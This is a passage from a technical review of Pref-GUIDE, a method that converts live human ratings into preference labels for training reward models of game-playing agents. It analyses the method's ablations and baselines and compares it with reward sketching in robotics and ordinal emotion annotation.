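| 60 | 30 seconds | 0.049 | 69,030 | 0.05 ohms |
| 120 | 1 minute | 0.099 | 135,660 | 0.02 ohms |
| 1,200 | 10 minutes | 1.0 | 719,400 | 0.0017 ohms |

Even at this considerable rate, the standard takes a minute to drift by 0.1, the no-preference margin. To drift that far between the first and last clips of a five-second window, it would have to change by about 1.3 per minute, fast enough to cross the whole scale in 90 seconds. Slow drift is therefore a poor reason to compare only clips within five seconds of each other, though it is a good reason not to compare the second minute with the ninth.

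A single abrupt change doesn't require such a short window either. It affects 0.4 percent of distinct pairs with a 10-clip window and about 5 percent with a 120-clip window, which is probably tolerable.

Repeated, rapid changes in an evaluator's generosity would better justify comparing only neighbouring moments. If generosity rises and falls by 0.2 around its average once a minute, it can change by 0.09 within a five-second window, 0.19 within a ten-second window and 0.4 within a thirty-second window. Evaluators might also be lenient at the start of each attempt and stricter towards the end, or stay annoyed for several seconds after a near miss. Since an attempt in the maze tasks lasts at most 15 seconds, a one-minute window would cover at least four attempts and mix very different situations.

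When Ji and Chen removed their window, the resulting agents performed worse. This supports some restriction on which clips to compare, but it provides little evidence about windows of ten seconds or a minute.

A proper test would train reward models with windows of perhaps 5, 10, 20, 60 and 120 clips, and one covering the whole session. Longer windows produce more pairs, so each model should get the same number of distinct pairs. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the extra data. The main outcome should be the agents' success rate, measured over several training runs and separately for each evaluator. The share of ties would show whether short windows waste many of their comparisons. Repeating the test with feedback shifted in time would show how much of any benefit comes from tolerance to delay.

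Researchers could also estimate a suitable window length before training any agents. They could take pairs of similar-looking clips rated by the same evaluator and plot the average difference in rating against the time between the clips. If the curve stayed flat for forty seconds and then rose, a five-second window would be needlessly short. The first few seconds of the curve would be less informative, since a slow-moving cursor could flatten it there.

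The program could use a longer window without comparing every pair in it. Pairing each clip with nine clips chosen at random from the following minute would produce about as many distinct pairs as now. The resistance between the first and last clips would fall from 4.4 to about 0.3 ohms, and the steady drift in the table would still move the standard by no more than 0.1 between any two clips compared.

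## Does Pref-GUIDE beat regression on the raw signal?

Reward models trained on local comparisons produced better agents than GUIDE's regression in all three tasks when the feedback came from the 15 evaluators who did best on the cognitive tests. Across all 50 evaluators, that advantage disappeared in one of the mazes. An extension called Pref-GUIDE Voting, which combines the judgements of all 50 people, did better than either method, but it uses fifty times as much feedback as one evaluator gives, so we can't attribute its lead to the comparisons alone.

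### One starting point, different rewards

Ji and Chen reused the GUIDE team's ratings and checkpoints, so each evaluator's GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE agents are identical until that evaluator leaves. Any later difference between them comes from the reward model or chance.

The human phase lasted 5 minutes in Bowling and 10 minutes in each maze task. The agents then trained for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in the mazes, whereas Zhang and colleagues continued for only 10. In the mazes, a reward model therefore replaced the evaluator for five-sixths of the training time instead of half, which makes this a harder test of the reward model than the original study.

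| Method | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Environment reward only | The same |
| DDPG Heuristic (mazes only) | Environment reward and an expert-designed dense reward | The same |
| GUIDE | Environment reward and live ratings | Regression model replaces the evaluator |
| Pref-GUIDE Individual | As in GUIDE | Model trained on one evaluator's comparisons replaces the evaluator |
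| Pref-GUIDE Voting | As in GUIDE | Model trained on the combined votes replaces the evaluator |

Each result is an average over five seeds, meaning five runs with different random numbers. Each human session took place only once, so for the three human-guided methods, the seeds can vary only what happened after the session.

The two DDPG baselines differ from the other methods in both phases, so comparisons with them are weak evidence about the reward models alone. A more useful baseline would resume from the human checkpoint with only the environment reward, because an agent that already finds the treasure fairly often might keep improving from the +10 without a model replacing the evaluator. Ji and Chen do not include this baseline, so when Pref-GUIDE beats GUIDE, Pref-GUIDE's reward model may be helping the agent or GUIDE's may be hindering it.

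The old ratings also continue to affect training for a while, because a resumed agent keeps learning from its stored experience, where the rewards presumably still include the evaluator's live feedback. At two steps per second, the human phase of a maze task contributes about 1,200 steps. If the program keeps all its experience and samples it evenly, those steps make up half of what the agent learns from after ten more minutes, and a sixth after fifty.

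Keeping the old rewards in stored experience suits GUIDE, because its regression model predicts the same ratings on the same scale. Scores learned from comparisons have no natural scale or zero point, so they may fit less well with the old rewards. Rescoring the stored experience with the new model could avoid the mismatch. Ji and Chen cite earlier preference-based work that relabels experience, but they do not say whether they did so.

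### One evaluator at a time

Comparing GUIDE with Pref-GUIDE Individual tests the conversion most directly, because both methods use one evaluator's ratings for each agent. Ji and Chen find that Individual outperforms GUIDE in all three tasks for the top 15 evaluators. For all 50 evaluators, Individual falls slightly below GUIDE in Find Treasure, but they mention no such reversal in Bowling or Hide and Seek.

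Pref-GUIDE presents these results as curves, without a table of scores, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the gaps. It calls the improvement for the top 15 significant but reports no statistical test. A test would be easy to add, since the two methods share a starting point for every evaluator and can be compared person by person.

Suppose success rates have a standard deviation of 15 points across evaluators, while the difference between the two methods for the same evaluator has a standard deviation of 8. With 15 evaluators, treating the methods as separate groups would give the average gap a standard error of about 5.5 points. Pairing each evaluator's results would reduce it to about 2.1.

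The reversal in Find Treasure is larger than "slightly below" suggests, because the 50 evaluators include the top 15. If Individual were 10 points ahead of regression for the top 15 and 1 point behind over the whole group, it would be almost 6 points behind for the other 35. These numbers are invented, but the reported results do imply that Individual trailed regression on average for those 35. Converting the ratings thus seems to have helped some evaluators' agents in this maze and harmed those of others, and regression was marginally the better choice for an evaluator picked at random.

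Ji and Chen attribute the reversal to bias and noise in the feedback of weaker evaluators. That is plausible, since subtracting one noisy rating from another increases random error, and slow reactions distort local comparisons more than they do regression. But the cognitive tests measure skills such as mental rotation and reaction time, and someone can do well on them and still rate carelessly. Still, Zhang and colleagues had already grouped evaluators this way for GUIDE, so Ji and Chen did not choose the grouping to favour their own method.

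A stronger analysis would plot the difference in success rate between Individual and GUIDE against reflex score for all 50 evaluators, without dividing them into groups. If misplaced ratings were the problem, slower evaluators should lose the most from the conversion. The losses should instead increase with the noise in an evaluator's ratings if the problem were random error. That noise could be measured, for example, by how much the ratings differ between similar clips a few seconds apart.

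### Removing the window or the margin

Ji and Chen also ran two ablations, each removing one part of Individual. One removed the moving window and took pairs from the whole session, and the other removed the no-preference margin. Both produced noticeably worse agents than the full method, although Ji and Chen tested them only with the top 15.

The version without the window still learns from comparisons, so its poorer results are evidence for comparing clips that are close in time, but not for using preferences instead of the raw signal. Comparing this version with GUIDE is a better test of that, since both use the whole session. If their agents do about equally well, most of Individual's advantage over GUIDE comes from only comparing clips that are close in time.

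Removing the window also changes the amount of data, because a ten-minute session contains about 67 times as many pairs as its five-second windows do. Ji and Chen do not say whether they used all the possible pairs or a sample. They also did not try other window lengths, so the ablation only compares five seconds with no limit.

The margin ablation may be flawed. The printed algorithm records a tie only when two ratings differ by less than the margin. Otherwise, it favours the later clip unless the earlier one has the higher rating. With a margin of zero, it can never record a tie, so it labels the later clip as better even when the two ratings are identical.

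If Ji and Chen set the margin to zero and changed nothing else, every pair of clips rated while the cursor stayed in one place became a false preference for the later clip. An evaluator who held the cursor still for thirty seconds would produce about 2,500 such labels, including those from windows that only partly overlap the still period. The reward model could learn from them to favour whatever tends to come later in an episode, such as a larger explored area. Ji and Chen attribute the drop in performance to overfitting to small, noisy differences. That would also do harm, but if the code follows the printed algorithm, their result doesn't show which of the two caused the drop. A fair ablation would keep exact ties at 0.5.

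### How 50 reward models vote

Pref-GUIDE Voting starts from the 50 reward models that Individual has already trained, one per evaluator. Algorithm 2 uses them to relabel pairs of clips:

1. Take a window of 10 clips and form its 45 pairs, as before.
2. Have all 50 models score both clips in a pair.
3. Count 1 for each model that scores the earlier clip higher by at least the margin, 0 for each model that scores the later clip higher by at least the margin, and 0.5 for each model whose two scores are closer than that.
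4. Divide the total by 50 and record the result as the label.
5. Train a final reward model on these labels with the same cross-entropy loss.

The label is now a soft label, which can take values between 0 and 1. If 30 models label clip A as better, 12 label clip B as better and 8 label the pair a tie, each tie counts as half and the label is (30 + 4) / 50 = 0.68. In the Bradley-Terry model, the loss for this pair is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.68 / 0.32), or about 0.75.

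| Models for A | Ties | Models for B | Soft label | Majority label | Best score difference for the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | A is better | No limit |
| 30 | 8 | 12 | 0.68 | A is better | 0.75 |
| 26 | 0 | 24 | 0.52 | A is better | 0.08 |
| 25 | 0 | 25 | 0.50 | No majority | 0 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.50 | No majority | 0 |

Soft labels recover some of the information that ordinary preference labels discard about how much better one clip is than another, provided that people disagree more often about small differences than about large ones. But they can't show why people disagree. In the last two rows, the label is the same whether half the population strongly prefers one clip and half strongly prefers the other, or everyone finds the clips equally good.

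In Voting, an evaluator's rating of a clip affects the labels only through that evaluator's model, which has one of the 50 votes. This should remove many isolated mistakes. If someone's mouse slips during a good move, Individual trains on the faulty rating, but in Voting that person's model may still score the move sensibly based on similar clips, and the other 49 models also vote.

Some of that benefit might not require other people. One evaluator's model could relabel that evaluator's own clips, and a second model could then be trained on the new labels. This would reduce the effect of the evaluator's slips without adding anyone else's opinion, but Ji and Chen do not test it.

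### What voting achieved

According to Ji and Chen, Voting performed best of all the methods in the main comparison, both for the top 15 and for all 50. It also outperformed the expert-designed reward in Find Treasure and Hide and Seek. They illustrate the votes with four pairs of Find Treasure clips. In one pair, the votes favoured an agent that explored the map over one that stalled near the start. In two others, they favoured moving towards a visible treasure over moving away from it. The vote on the fourth pair, two equally exploratory clips, was nearly tied. These judgements are sensible, but most people would find them easy.

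Beating the expert-designed reward is less impressive than it sounds, because that reward is not guaranteed to be the best possible one. Zhang and colleagues described it as an upper bound for GUIDE because experts had engineered it and it had no noise or delay. But if its bonus for being close to a visible target depends on straight-line distance, the agent may gain by standing next to the treasure on the wrong side of a wall, when the only way in leads around the maze. People watching the agent could recognise the detour as progress.

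The amount of feedback also differs greatly. GUIDE and Individual build each maze agent's reward model from ten minutes of ratings, while Voting uses ten minutes from each of 50 people, or more than eight hours. A team that already has these recordings might as well use them all, but one deciding how to collect new feedback would want to know how Voting performs with 5 or 10 evaluators, and whether 50 minutes of feedback from one person would work as well as ten minutes from each of five people.

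Ji and Chen present a second analysis as evidence of robustness. At several points in training, they calculate the share of evaluators whose agents have reached a given level of performance, and Voting has the highest share throughout. In GUIDE and Individual, this share measures how many people can train a good agent on their own. In Voting, once an evaluator has left, their agent's guidance comes almost entirely from other people. A weak evaluator's agent may do well because the population's judgement has replaced that person's own, so the result doesn't show that Voting extracts more from weak feedback.

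Voting performed about equally well for the top 15 evaluators and for all 50. Ji and Chen argue that the weaker evaluators did not drag it down because aggregation dilutes the noise while keeping the useful signal. But the method description sets the number of voting models at 50. If the same 50 models also voted in the top-15 condition, the two conditions had almost the same source of guidance and differed mainly in which agents it trained, so similar results would be unsurprising. However, Ji and Chen's discussion refers to training "on just the Top 15", which suggests that only 15 models voted. In that case the result is more interesting, because adding 35 evaluators with lower test scores made little difference.

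### Majority votes and pooled ratings

Two further ablations test how Voting combines people's feedback. The first replaces each soft label with the majority choice. The voters and pairs stay the same, so this ablation isolates the value of recording how many models agreed. Soft labels did better in all three tasks. That makes sense, because a majority label treats a vote of 26 to 24 like a unanimous one, so training keeps pushing the two scores further apart in both cases.

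The second ablation drops the vote. It pools the preference labels of all 50 evaluators to train a single reward model for every agent. Pooling did worse than Voting in both mazes but better in Bowling. Ji and Chen report this Bowling result in their text but also describe Voting as consistently better across all three tasks.

They explain the failure in the mazes by conflicting labels, since different people may have opposite preferences between similar clips. Conflict alone is not fatal, though, because pooled labels that split 70 to 30 teach the network much the same as soft labels of 0.7. Pooling and Voting differ in other ways that may matter more:

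- In the pooled data, only one person judges each pair, while in Voting 50 models judge the same pair.
- Pooling keeps the labels that came from slips and late reactions, and Voting replaces them with the models' predictions.
- The pooled data for a maze contain about 2.7 million labels on 60,000 clips. The final Voting model may see far fewer clips, depending on whether the program relabels everyone's clips or only those of the evaluator whose agent it is about to train.

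The last difference might explain the exception. Bowling provides only half as much feedback per person, so each voting model has less to learn from, and pooling everyone's labels to train a single network may help more than it hurts. The feedback in Bowling also looked more consistent on Ji and Chen's maps, which would leave less noise for the vote to remove. The exception could also be due to chance. In the GUIDE study, Zhang and colleagues tested each Bowling checkpoint on a single game of ten rolls, compared with 100 episodes in the mazes, and all the methods performed about equally.

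### Who ends up on the winning side

Ji and Chen also counted how often each group of evaluators contributed to the winning side of a vote. The last column below, which is not in their paper, compares the top and bottom groups, which have 15 members each.

| Task | Top 15 (30% of evaluators) | Middle 20 (40%) | Bottom 15 (30%) | Top 15 relative to bottom 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 30.78% | 39.22% | 30.00% | 2.6% more |
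| Find Treasure | 29.85% | 40.38% | 29.77% | 0.3% more |
| Hide and Seek 1v1 | 30.96% | 40.08% | 28.96% | 6.9% more |

Each group's share is close to its share of the population, and Ji and Chen conclude that no group dominates the consensus. The figures are also relevant to their explanation for the reversal in Find Treasure. If evaluators with low test scores had given much noisier feedback in that task, their models would probably have been outvoted more often, but the top and bottom groups contributed almost exactly the same number of winning votes.

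This weakens the explanation but doesn't refute it. If all 50 models were scoring clips roughly at random, every group would also win in proportion to its size. And if all of them had picked up the same crude pattern, such as a preference for views with more explored area, they would agree regardless of how well people had rated. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know the size of the typical majority. A typical vote of 45 to 5 would indicate that the models had learned something in common, while 27 to 23 would be close to what random scoring produces.

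The equal shares also show that Voting does little to reduce the influence of weak evaluators as a group. Algorithm 2 gives every model one vote, although Ji and Chen write that aggregation reduces the weight of unreliable signals. Unreliable models can lose influence only when their errors cancel out or their scores are too close together to count as a preference.

### Which baselines are missing

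The experiments vary three things: whether the reward model learns from numbers or preferences, whether it compares only nearby moments, and whether it combines feedback from several people. The table shows which combinations Ji and Chen tested.

| The reward model fits | One evaluator, whole session | One evaluator, five-second windows | All 50 evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | GUIDE | Not tested | Not tested |
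| Preference labels | Individual without the window | Individual | Voting, majority vote, pooled labels |

The empty cell in the middle column calls for a regression that removes the evaluator's general level within each window but keeps the size of the differences. For two clips in a window, it would minimise

( [r(A) − r(B)] − [f(A) − f(B)] )²

where r is the model's score and f the rating. In the earlier window with ratings of 0.10, 0.16, 0.40 and −0.20, the average is 0.115, so the clips stand at −0.015, 0.045, 0.285 and −0.315 relative to it. Adding 0.3 to every rating leaves these values unchanged, just as it leaves the preference labels unchanged. Fitting all the pairwise differences is equivalent to subtracting the window's average from both the ratings and the scores and then fitting what remains. The program must centre the scores too. Otherwise it would teach the model that the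 average clip in an excellent window is no better than the average clip in a terrible one.

If this regression matched Individual, local comparison would explain Individual's advantage over GUIDE, and turning the differences into labels would be unnecessary. If Individual still did better, discarding the size of the differences, or treating small ones as ties, would be useful in itself.

In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) have since analyzed a close relative of this baseline theoretically. They compare ordinary regression on rewards with regression on the differences between rewards for actions taken in the same context. They assume that each context may add an arbitrary amount to all of its rewards, much as an evaluator's mood may raise or lower every rating in a window. When the learner chooses from a finite list of candidate reward functions, their error bound for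 ordinary regression includes a term for this shift that more data cannot remove, while their bound for regression on differences has no such term.

Using differences does not always work better. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues with 200 contexts and 8 actions in each, ordinary regression chose better actions when there was no shift and the data seldom contained both good and bad actions from the same context. As the shift grew, regression on differences did better. Neighbouring clips in a maze also tend to be alike, so the result for GUIDE's data would probably depend on how much the evaluators' standards changed. The analogy is loose, because Lee and colleagues draw their contexts independently, while Pref-GUIDE's windows overlap and each clip follows from the one before.

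The other untested combination, regression averaged across evaluators, needs no new theory. GUIDE already trains a regression model for every evaluator, so researchers could put all 50 models on a common scale and use their average prediction as the reward. Errors that are independent across people would shrink by a factor of about seven, the square root of 50. Ji and Chen compare Voting with reward models built from one person's ratings and with other ways of combining preferences, but not with combined regression models, so averaging across people might account for most of Voting's lead.

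This baseline would also help show whether evaluators' standards drift together. If each evaluator becomes generous or strict at different times, for unrelated reasons, averaging 50 regression models would remove most of that variation without any comparisons. But if nearly everyone becomes stricter as the agent improves, all 50 models contain the same error. In the earlier example, where a falling standard led regression to score exploring above heading for the goal, averaging 50 such models would leave the ranking wrong. Voting should therefore beat the average clearly if standards rise together, and only narrowly if each person's standard changes independently.

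A third variant would keep Algorithm 2 but use the 50 regression models as the voters. This would work because the algorithm uses only each model's score for each clip, provided the regression scores suit the margin. If the resulting agents were equally good, training the voters on preferences would have added nothing.

These experiments would not require new evaluators. Ji released 31.2 gigabytes of data in August 2025 under a licence that permits reuse, but the single archive is labelled as checkpoints, so researchers would first have to confirm that it or the accompanying code includes the ratings. Ji and Chen say one desktop computer with a single graphics card can run the experiments. If the mazes run at normal speed, testing one method in one maze with five 50-minute seeds for each of the top 15 evaluators would take 62.5 hours. Including all 50 evaluators would take about 208 hours.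 The study appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, and there seems to be no independent replication yet.

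## Where else are continuous ratings turned into rankings?

Six years before Pref-GUIDE, researchers at DeepMind trained robots on rankings extracted from hand-drawn reward curves. Emotion researchers had already begun to turn continuous ratings into rankings, because people who rate feelings seem to be more consistent when comparing two moments than when giving exact scores. Both approaches compare different moments than Pref-GUIDE does, and the robot system also has a fixed reference point that Pref-GUIDE lacks.

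### Drawing a robot's progress

In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019), annotators watched recordings of a robot arm attempting tasks such as stacking a green block on a red one. Under the video, they drew a curve between 0 and 1 to show how close the robot seemed to finishing the task. They drew into a green band at the top only when the robot had achieved the goal. Moving the cursor sideways moved the video forwards or backwards, so annotators could recheck any moment. One person could rate hundreds of frames per minute this way.

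Cabi and colleagues observed, without giving figures, that annotators largely agreed on which moments of an episode were better but often differed in the overall scale of their curves. One person might draw a half-finished stack at 0.5 and another at 0.3. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the reward model to rank frames within each episode instead of fitting it to the heights of the curves.

The network is trained with two losses. In the formulas below, s is the height of the sketch and r is the model's score, which also lies between 0 and 1. For two frames of the same episode,

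ranking loss = max(0, r(worse) − r(better) + 0.1), if s(better) − s(worse) > 0.2

Pairs whose heights differ by 0.2 or less have no ranking loss. For every single frame x,

success loss = max(0, 0.9 − r(x)), if s(x) > 0.85

success loss = max(0, r(x) − 0.7), if s(x) < 0.85

The total is the ranking loss plus 10 times the success loss.

Suppose an annotator draws 0.50 when the gripper holds the green block and 0.90 when the block rests on the red one, and the model scores these frames 0.62 and 0.66. The annotator's two values differ by more than 0.2, so the ranking loss is 0.62 − 0.66 + 0.1 = 0.06. The later frame counts as a success, but its score is 0.24 below the required 0.9. The earlier frame scores below its limit of 0.7, so it adds no success loss. The total is 0.06 + 10 × 0.24 = 2.46, almost all of it from the success loss.

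If a second annotator rated the same two frames 0.25 and 0.88, the ranking losses would be the same, but regression would have to fit both the first annotator's 0.50 and the second's 0.25 for the earlier frame.

Both formulas are *hinge losses*, which fall to zero once the scores are far enough apart. They then stop pushing the scores apart, unlike Pref-GUIDE's cross-entropy loss, so dropping close pairs is less risky for Cabi and colleagues than it would be for Ji and Chen.

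### A level that all episodes share

Rankings within episodes can't show whether one episode went better than another. Suppose the robot stays far from the blocks for most of an episode and moves a little closer at the end. The annotator might draw a curve that rises from 0 to 0.25. A model trained on the ranking loss alone could give the last frame of this failed episode the same score as a frame showing a finished stack, since each is the best frame of its own episode.

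The success loss rules this out by requiring a score of at least 0.9 for a finished stack in any episode and at most 0.7 for anything unfinished. It also separates frames that the ranking loss ignores. For example, heights of 0.80 and 0.90 are too close to count as a ranked pair, but only the second is a success, so their scores must differ by at least 0.2.

Annotators still have to make one absolute judgement, and agree on it: whether the robot has achieved the goal. This is much easier than deciding whether a half-finished stack deserves 0.3 or 0.5. Below the success threshold, neither loss fixes the order of frames from different episodes. If one episode contains a frame at 0.30 and another contains one at 0.60, the model has to infer their order from frames that look similar.

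A shared level matters especially because the reward model has to score far more behaviour than people rated. Cabi and colleagues collected sketches for 894 lifting episodes and 1,201 stacking episodes, about 2 and 3 percent of the 37,900 episodes they used for those two tasks. The model then scored the rest, including recordings of other tasks and of a robot moving at random. The agents learned from this stored data without practising on the robot.

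| Task and training data | Familiar objects | Harder objects and positions | Green objects never seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting, all stored episodes | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Lifting, lifting episodes only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stacking, all stored episodes | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Stacking, stacking episodes only | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The reward model was the same whether an agent learned from all episodes or only from those of its own task. The large gap between the two settings suggests that the model's scores were useful well beyond the task-specific recordings. But Cabi and colleagues did not train a second reward model by regression on the sketches, so the results can't show how much the ranking contributed.

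In another experiment, the robot learned to insert a USB key while an operator kept refining the reward model. With 100 sketched demonstrations and about 65 further sketches, its success rate exceeded 80 percent within eight hours.

Agents also found undesired behaviour that the early reward models scored highly, which Cabi and colleagues call "delusions". Annotators then sketched rewards for some of those episodes, and the team retrained the model, usually two or three times per task. Pref-GUIDE has no such step, because its evaluators have left by the time an agent could exploit an error.

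Sketching suits tasks where people can reliably tell which of two moments is further along. Cabi and colleagues exclude tasks where varying the speed is important and tasks with cycles, such as walking. A walking robot passes through the same postures with every stride, so a frame with the left foot forward is neither ahead of nor behind one with the right foot forward. Searching a maze can present a similar difficulty. Someone watching a recording can see that a corridor is a dead end, but a live evaluator in GUIDE has to rate the agent before knowing this.

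### Sketches without rankings

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used the same kind of drawing in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* but returned to regression. Their agent had to collect apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge or, in another version, without touching certain red blocks. Contractors sketched rewards for short videos, and the reward model learned to match the heights of the sketched curves by minimising squared error.

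To keep the heights comparable, the instructions tied them to what was visible, on a scale from −10 to 10. Contractors were to draw 0 if no apple was in view, 2.5 for a distant apple, 5 for a close one, 7.5 for a closer one and 10 only if the agent was very close, but −10 as soon as the agent came near the edge or a red block. The instructions stressed that a height of 5 should mean the same distance in every video, and encouraged contractors to go over a curve several times until it looked right.

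Rahtz and colleagues then checked the sketches by plotting many of them in a grid to look for obvious problems and by examining statistics such as the highest and lowest value in each sketch. They also trained a small reward model and ranked the sketches by how badly it fitted them. The sketches it fitted worst often contained mistakes, so the team corrected them, retrained the model and repeated the process until they found no more problems.

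When the danger was the arena's edge, the resulting agent ate about two of the three apples on average, while an agent trained on simple labels (good, unsafe or neutral) ate barely one. Detailed ratings clearly helped here, even without being converted to rankings. However, only one contractor drew each batch of sketches, which avoided the differences between annotators that caused problems for Cabi and colleagues.

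The exact heights of the sketches still caused problems. Because the sketches rewarded being near an apple, the agent would have done best by standing beside it forever. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a bonus of 100 whenever the predicted reward, on a scale from −1 to 1, reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, which was meant to indicate that the agent had eaten the apple. The agent became sensitive to small prediction errors, and heights varied between sketches, mostly because distances were hard to judge in the somewhat blurry videos. Rankings would tolerate that variation better, but a model trained only on rankings has no fixed 0.7 or 0.1 to trigger the bonus.

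### Why emotion researchers use rankings

Emotion researchers face a problem much like GUIDE's. In a program called FeelTrace, people watch a recording and move a cursor to rate the emotion they perceive in someone, typically on a scale from −1 to 1. They often rate valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal (or activation), from calm to excited. The ratings form a continuous curve called a *trace*.

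Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso (2021), in *The Ordinal Nature of Emotions*, argue that such ratings are best treated as a ranking. They draw partly on Helson's adaptation level, the moving neutral point that might also explain the virtual-dog ratings. If people judge each moment against recent experience, they doubt that equal ratings at different points in a session mean the same thing.

Their evidence on agreement comes from SEMAINE, a collection of recordings. The figures below are values of Cronbach's alpha, a measure of agreement for which researchers usually accept 0.7 or more.

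| Dimension | Average level of the trace | Average size of rises | Average size of falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Activation | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Intensity | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Annotators agreed very well on how pleasant a recording was on average, but poorly on how much the pleasantness rose and fell within it. Cabi and colleagues observed almost the reverse in people rating robot episodes, who agreed within episodes but differed in their overall scale. A robot's progress has visible stages, such as grasping a block, whereas a change of mood may have none. Local judgements are therefore not always more reliable than overall ones, and nobody has measured which pattern GUIDE's evaluators follow.

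However, the figures measure the size of changes, and two people can agree that there was a rise but disagree about its size. *Using Agreement on Direction of Change to Build Rank-Based Emotion Classifiers* (Parthasarathy, Cowie and Busso, 2016) builds on earlier findings that evaluators are more consistent about relations such as the direction of change than about absolute scores. If that also holds for GUIDE, preference labels keep the more reliable part of the ratings, while the untested regression on differences would also keep the less reliable sizes.

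Yannakakis and colleagues also review studies in which participants either rated the intensity of emotions with numbers or said which of two cases was more intense and by how much. Scales reconstructed from the comparisons had alpha values of 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.82 to 0.87 for the numerical ratings. This is good evidence for *asking* people to compare, which Ji and Chen did not do.

*Ranking Emotional Attributes with Deep Neural Networks* (Parthasarathy, Lotfian and Busso, 2017) cites studies in which training models on preferences from such data had significant advantages over classification and regression. The paper uses RankNet, a neural network trained on pairs with essentially the same formula as Pref-GUIDE's. Preference learning is most naturally suited to retrieval, such as finding the calmest recordings in a large collection, because only the order matters there. A reinforcement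 learning agent adds up scores, so a model that orders clips better is not necessarily a better source of reward.

### From a trace to labels

*The Arousal video Game AnnotatIoN (AGAIN) Dataset* (Melhart, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2021) describes a conversion much like Pref-GUIDE's. Each of 124 people played nine short games. After two minutes of play, they watched a replay and traced their own arousal, because rating while playing would have been too demanding. The scale had no upper or lower limit, so a player could always go higher than before, unlike a GUIDE evaluator who had already reached +1.

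The researchers cut each trace into three-second windows, averaged each window and allowed for a one-second delay. They rescaled every session to run from 0 to 1, then compared each window with the next. If arousal changed by less than 10 percent of the session's range, they discarded the pair. Pref-GUIDE always uses a margin of 0.1, whereas AGAIN's rule would give a margin of 0.03 for an evaluator whose ratings stay between 0 and 0.3. A single slip of the mouse to −1 would raise the margin to 0.13, so a margin based on the range needs protection from outliers.

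Arousal stayed within the 10 percent bound in 31,204 of 40,516 windows (77 percent), rose in 5,266 and fell in 4,046. A modest margin can therefore remove most comparisons between neighbouring windows. Comparing only neighbours can also miss gradual change. If arousal rose by 1 percent of the range in every window, every pair would be discarded, even though the changes would add up to 39 percent over a two-minute session.

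Melhart and colleagues trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to predict from the game data whether arousal had gone up or down. Accuracy ranged from 58.06 to 82.50 percent, depending on the game and the data used. Each pair appeared in both orders, so random guessing would score 50 percent.

Arousal tended to rise during play, and one of the general features was the time since the start, which a model could use to identify the later of two windows. In the shooting game *Shootout*, arousal rose in 471 of the 812 windows with a clear change. A model that had learned only to pick the later window would have been right 58.0 percent of the time, about as often as the weakest model in the study. Including each pair in both orders doesn't prevent this. The explored area in GUIDE's mazes could give Pref-GUIDE's reward models the same shortcut.

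### Other references and margins

AGAIN is still in use. *Resource-Constrained Affect Modelling via Variance Regularisation Pruning* (2026), for example, evaluates its method on three of AGAIN's games. Researchers have tried several alternatives to comparing each window with the next.

*Towards General Models of Player Experience* (2021) compares each window with the average of all earlier windows in the session. This can detect slow changes that comparing neighbouring windows would miss, but it is also more affected by drift in the evaluator's standards. If an evaluator's generosity fell steadily by 0.8 over ten minutes, the last window would be rated about 0.4 too low relative to the average of the earlier ones. Between neighbouring three-second windows, the error would be only 0.004.

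*Privileged Contrastive Pretraining for Multimodal Affect Modelling* (2025) labels each window as high or low arousal by comparing it with the average of its session. This removes differences between people and between sessions, but not drift within a session. If a rater's standard moved steadily in one direction, too many early windows would fall on one side of the average and too many late ones on the other. *Emotions as Ambiguity-aware Ordinal Representations* (2025) instead uses the rating trace's rate of change, which cancels a constant offset but keeps the size of each change.

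*LaScA* (Pinitas and Maglogiannis, 2026) compares neighbouring windows of three or five seconds in videos of people's faces and voices. It keeps a pair only if the rating changes by more than 10 or 20 percent of its current value. Subtracting one rating from another removes the effect of an annotator's overall level, but this relative margin brings some of it back. A rise from 0.10 to 0.16 is a 60 percent change, so *LaScA* keeps the pair. If a more generous annotator rated both moments 0.6 higher, the rise from 0.70 to 0.76 would be under 9 percent, and it would discard the pair. The direction of the labels wouldn't change, but an annotator's generosity would affect which moments the model learns from.

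A larger margin also makes results harder to compare. *The Pixels and Sounds of Emotion* (2021) tests five margins between 0 and 0.75 on arousal traces from games and reports accuracies up to 32 percent above a random baseline. If the margin also removes close pairs from the test data, accuracy can rise just because the remaining pairs are easier to rank. Evaluating a reward model by the agent's success rate avoids this problem.

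When several people rate the same recording, researchers can average the traces and then compare, or compare within each trace and then vote. Pinitas and Maglogiannis average first. *Can Large Language Models Capture Video Game Engagement?* (2025) uses a majority vote on whether engagement rose or fell between three-second windows, which gives 1,440 comparisons across 20 games. Suppose two annotators record a rise of 0.1 and a third records a fall of 0.5. The average falls by 0.1, but the majority says engagement rose. Like Pref-GUIDE Voting, this stops one person with an unusually wide scale from deciding the label, but it would also outvote someone who noticed an important failure.

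### What Pref-GUIDE could borrow

The main designs differ as follows:

| Design | When people rate | What the program compares | Small differences | Fixed reference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pref-GUIDE | Live | Clips up to 4.5 seconds apart | Become ties below 5% of the scale | None |
| Cabi and colleagues | On a recording they can rewind | Frames in the same episode, usually 20 seconds long | No ranking loss at 0.2 or less | Success |
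| Rahtz and colleagues | On a recording they can rewind | Nothing (regression on the heights) | Kept | Described distances and dangers |
| Melhart and colleagues | On a replay of their own game | Neighbouring windows of 3 seconds | Discarded below 10% of the session's range | None |
| Pinitas and Maglogiannis | On recorded videos | Neighbouring windows of 3 or 5 seconds | Discarded unless above 10% or 20% of the current value | None |

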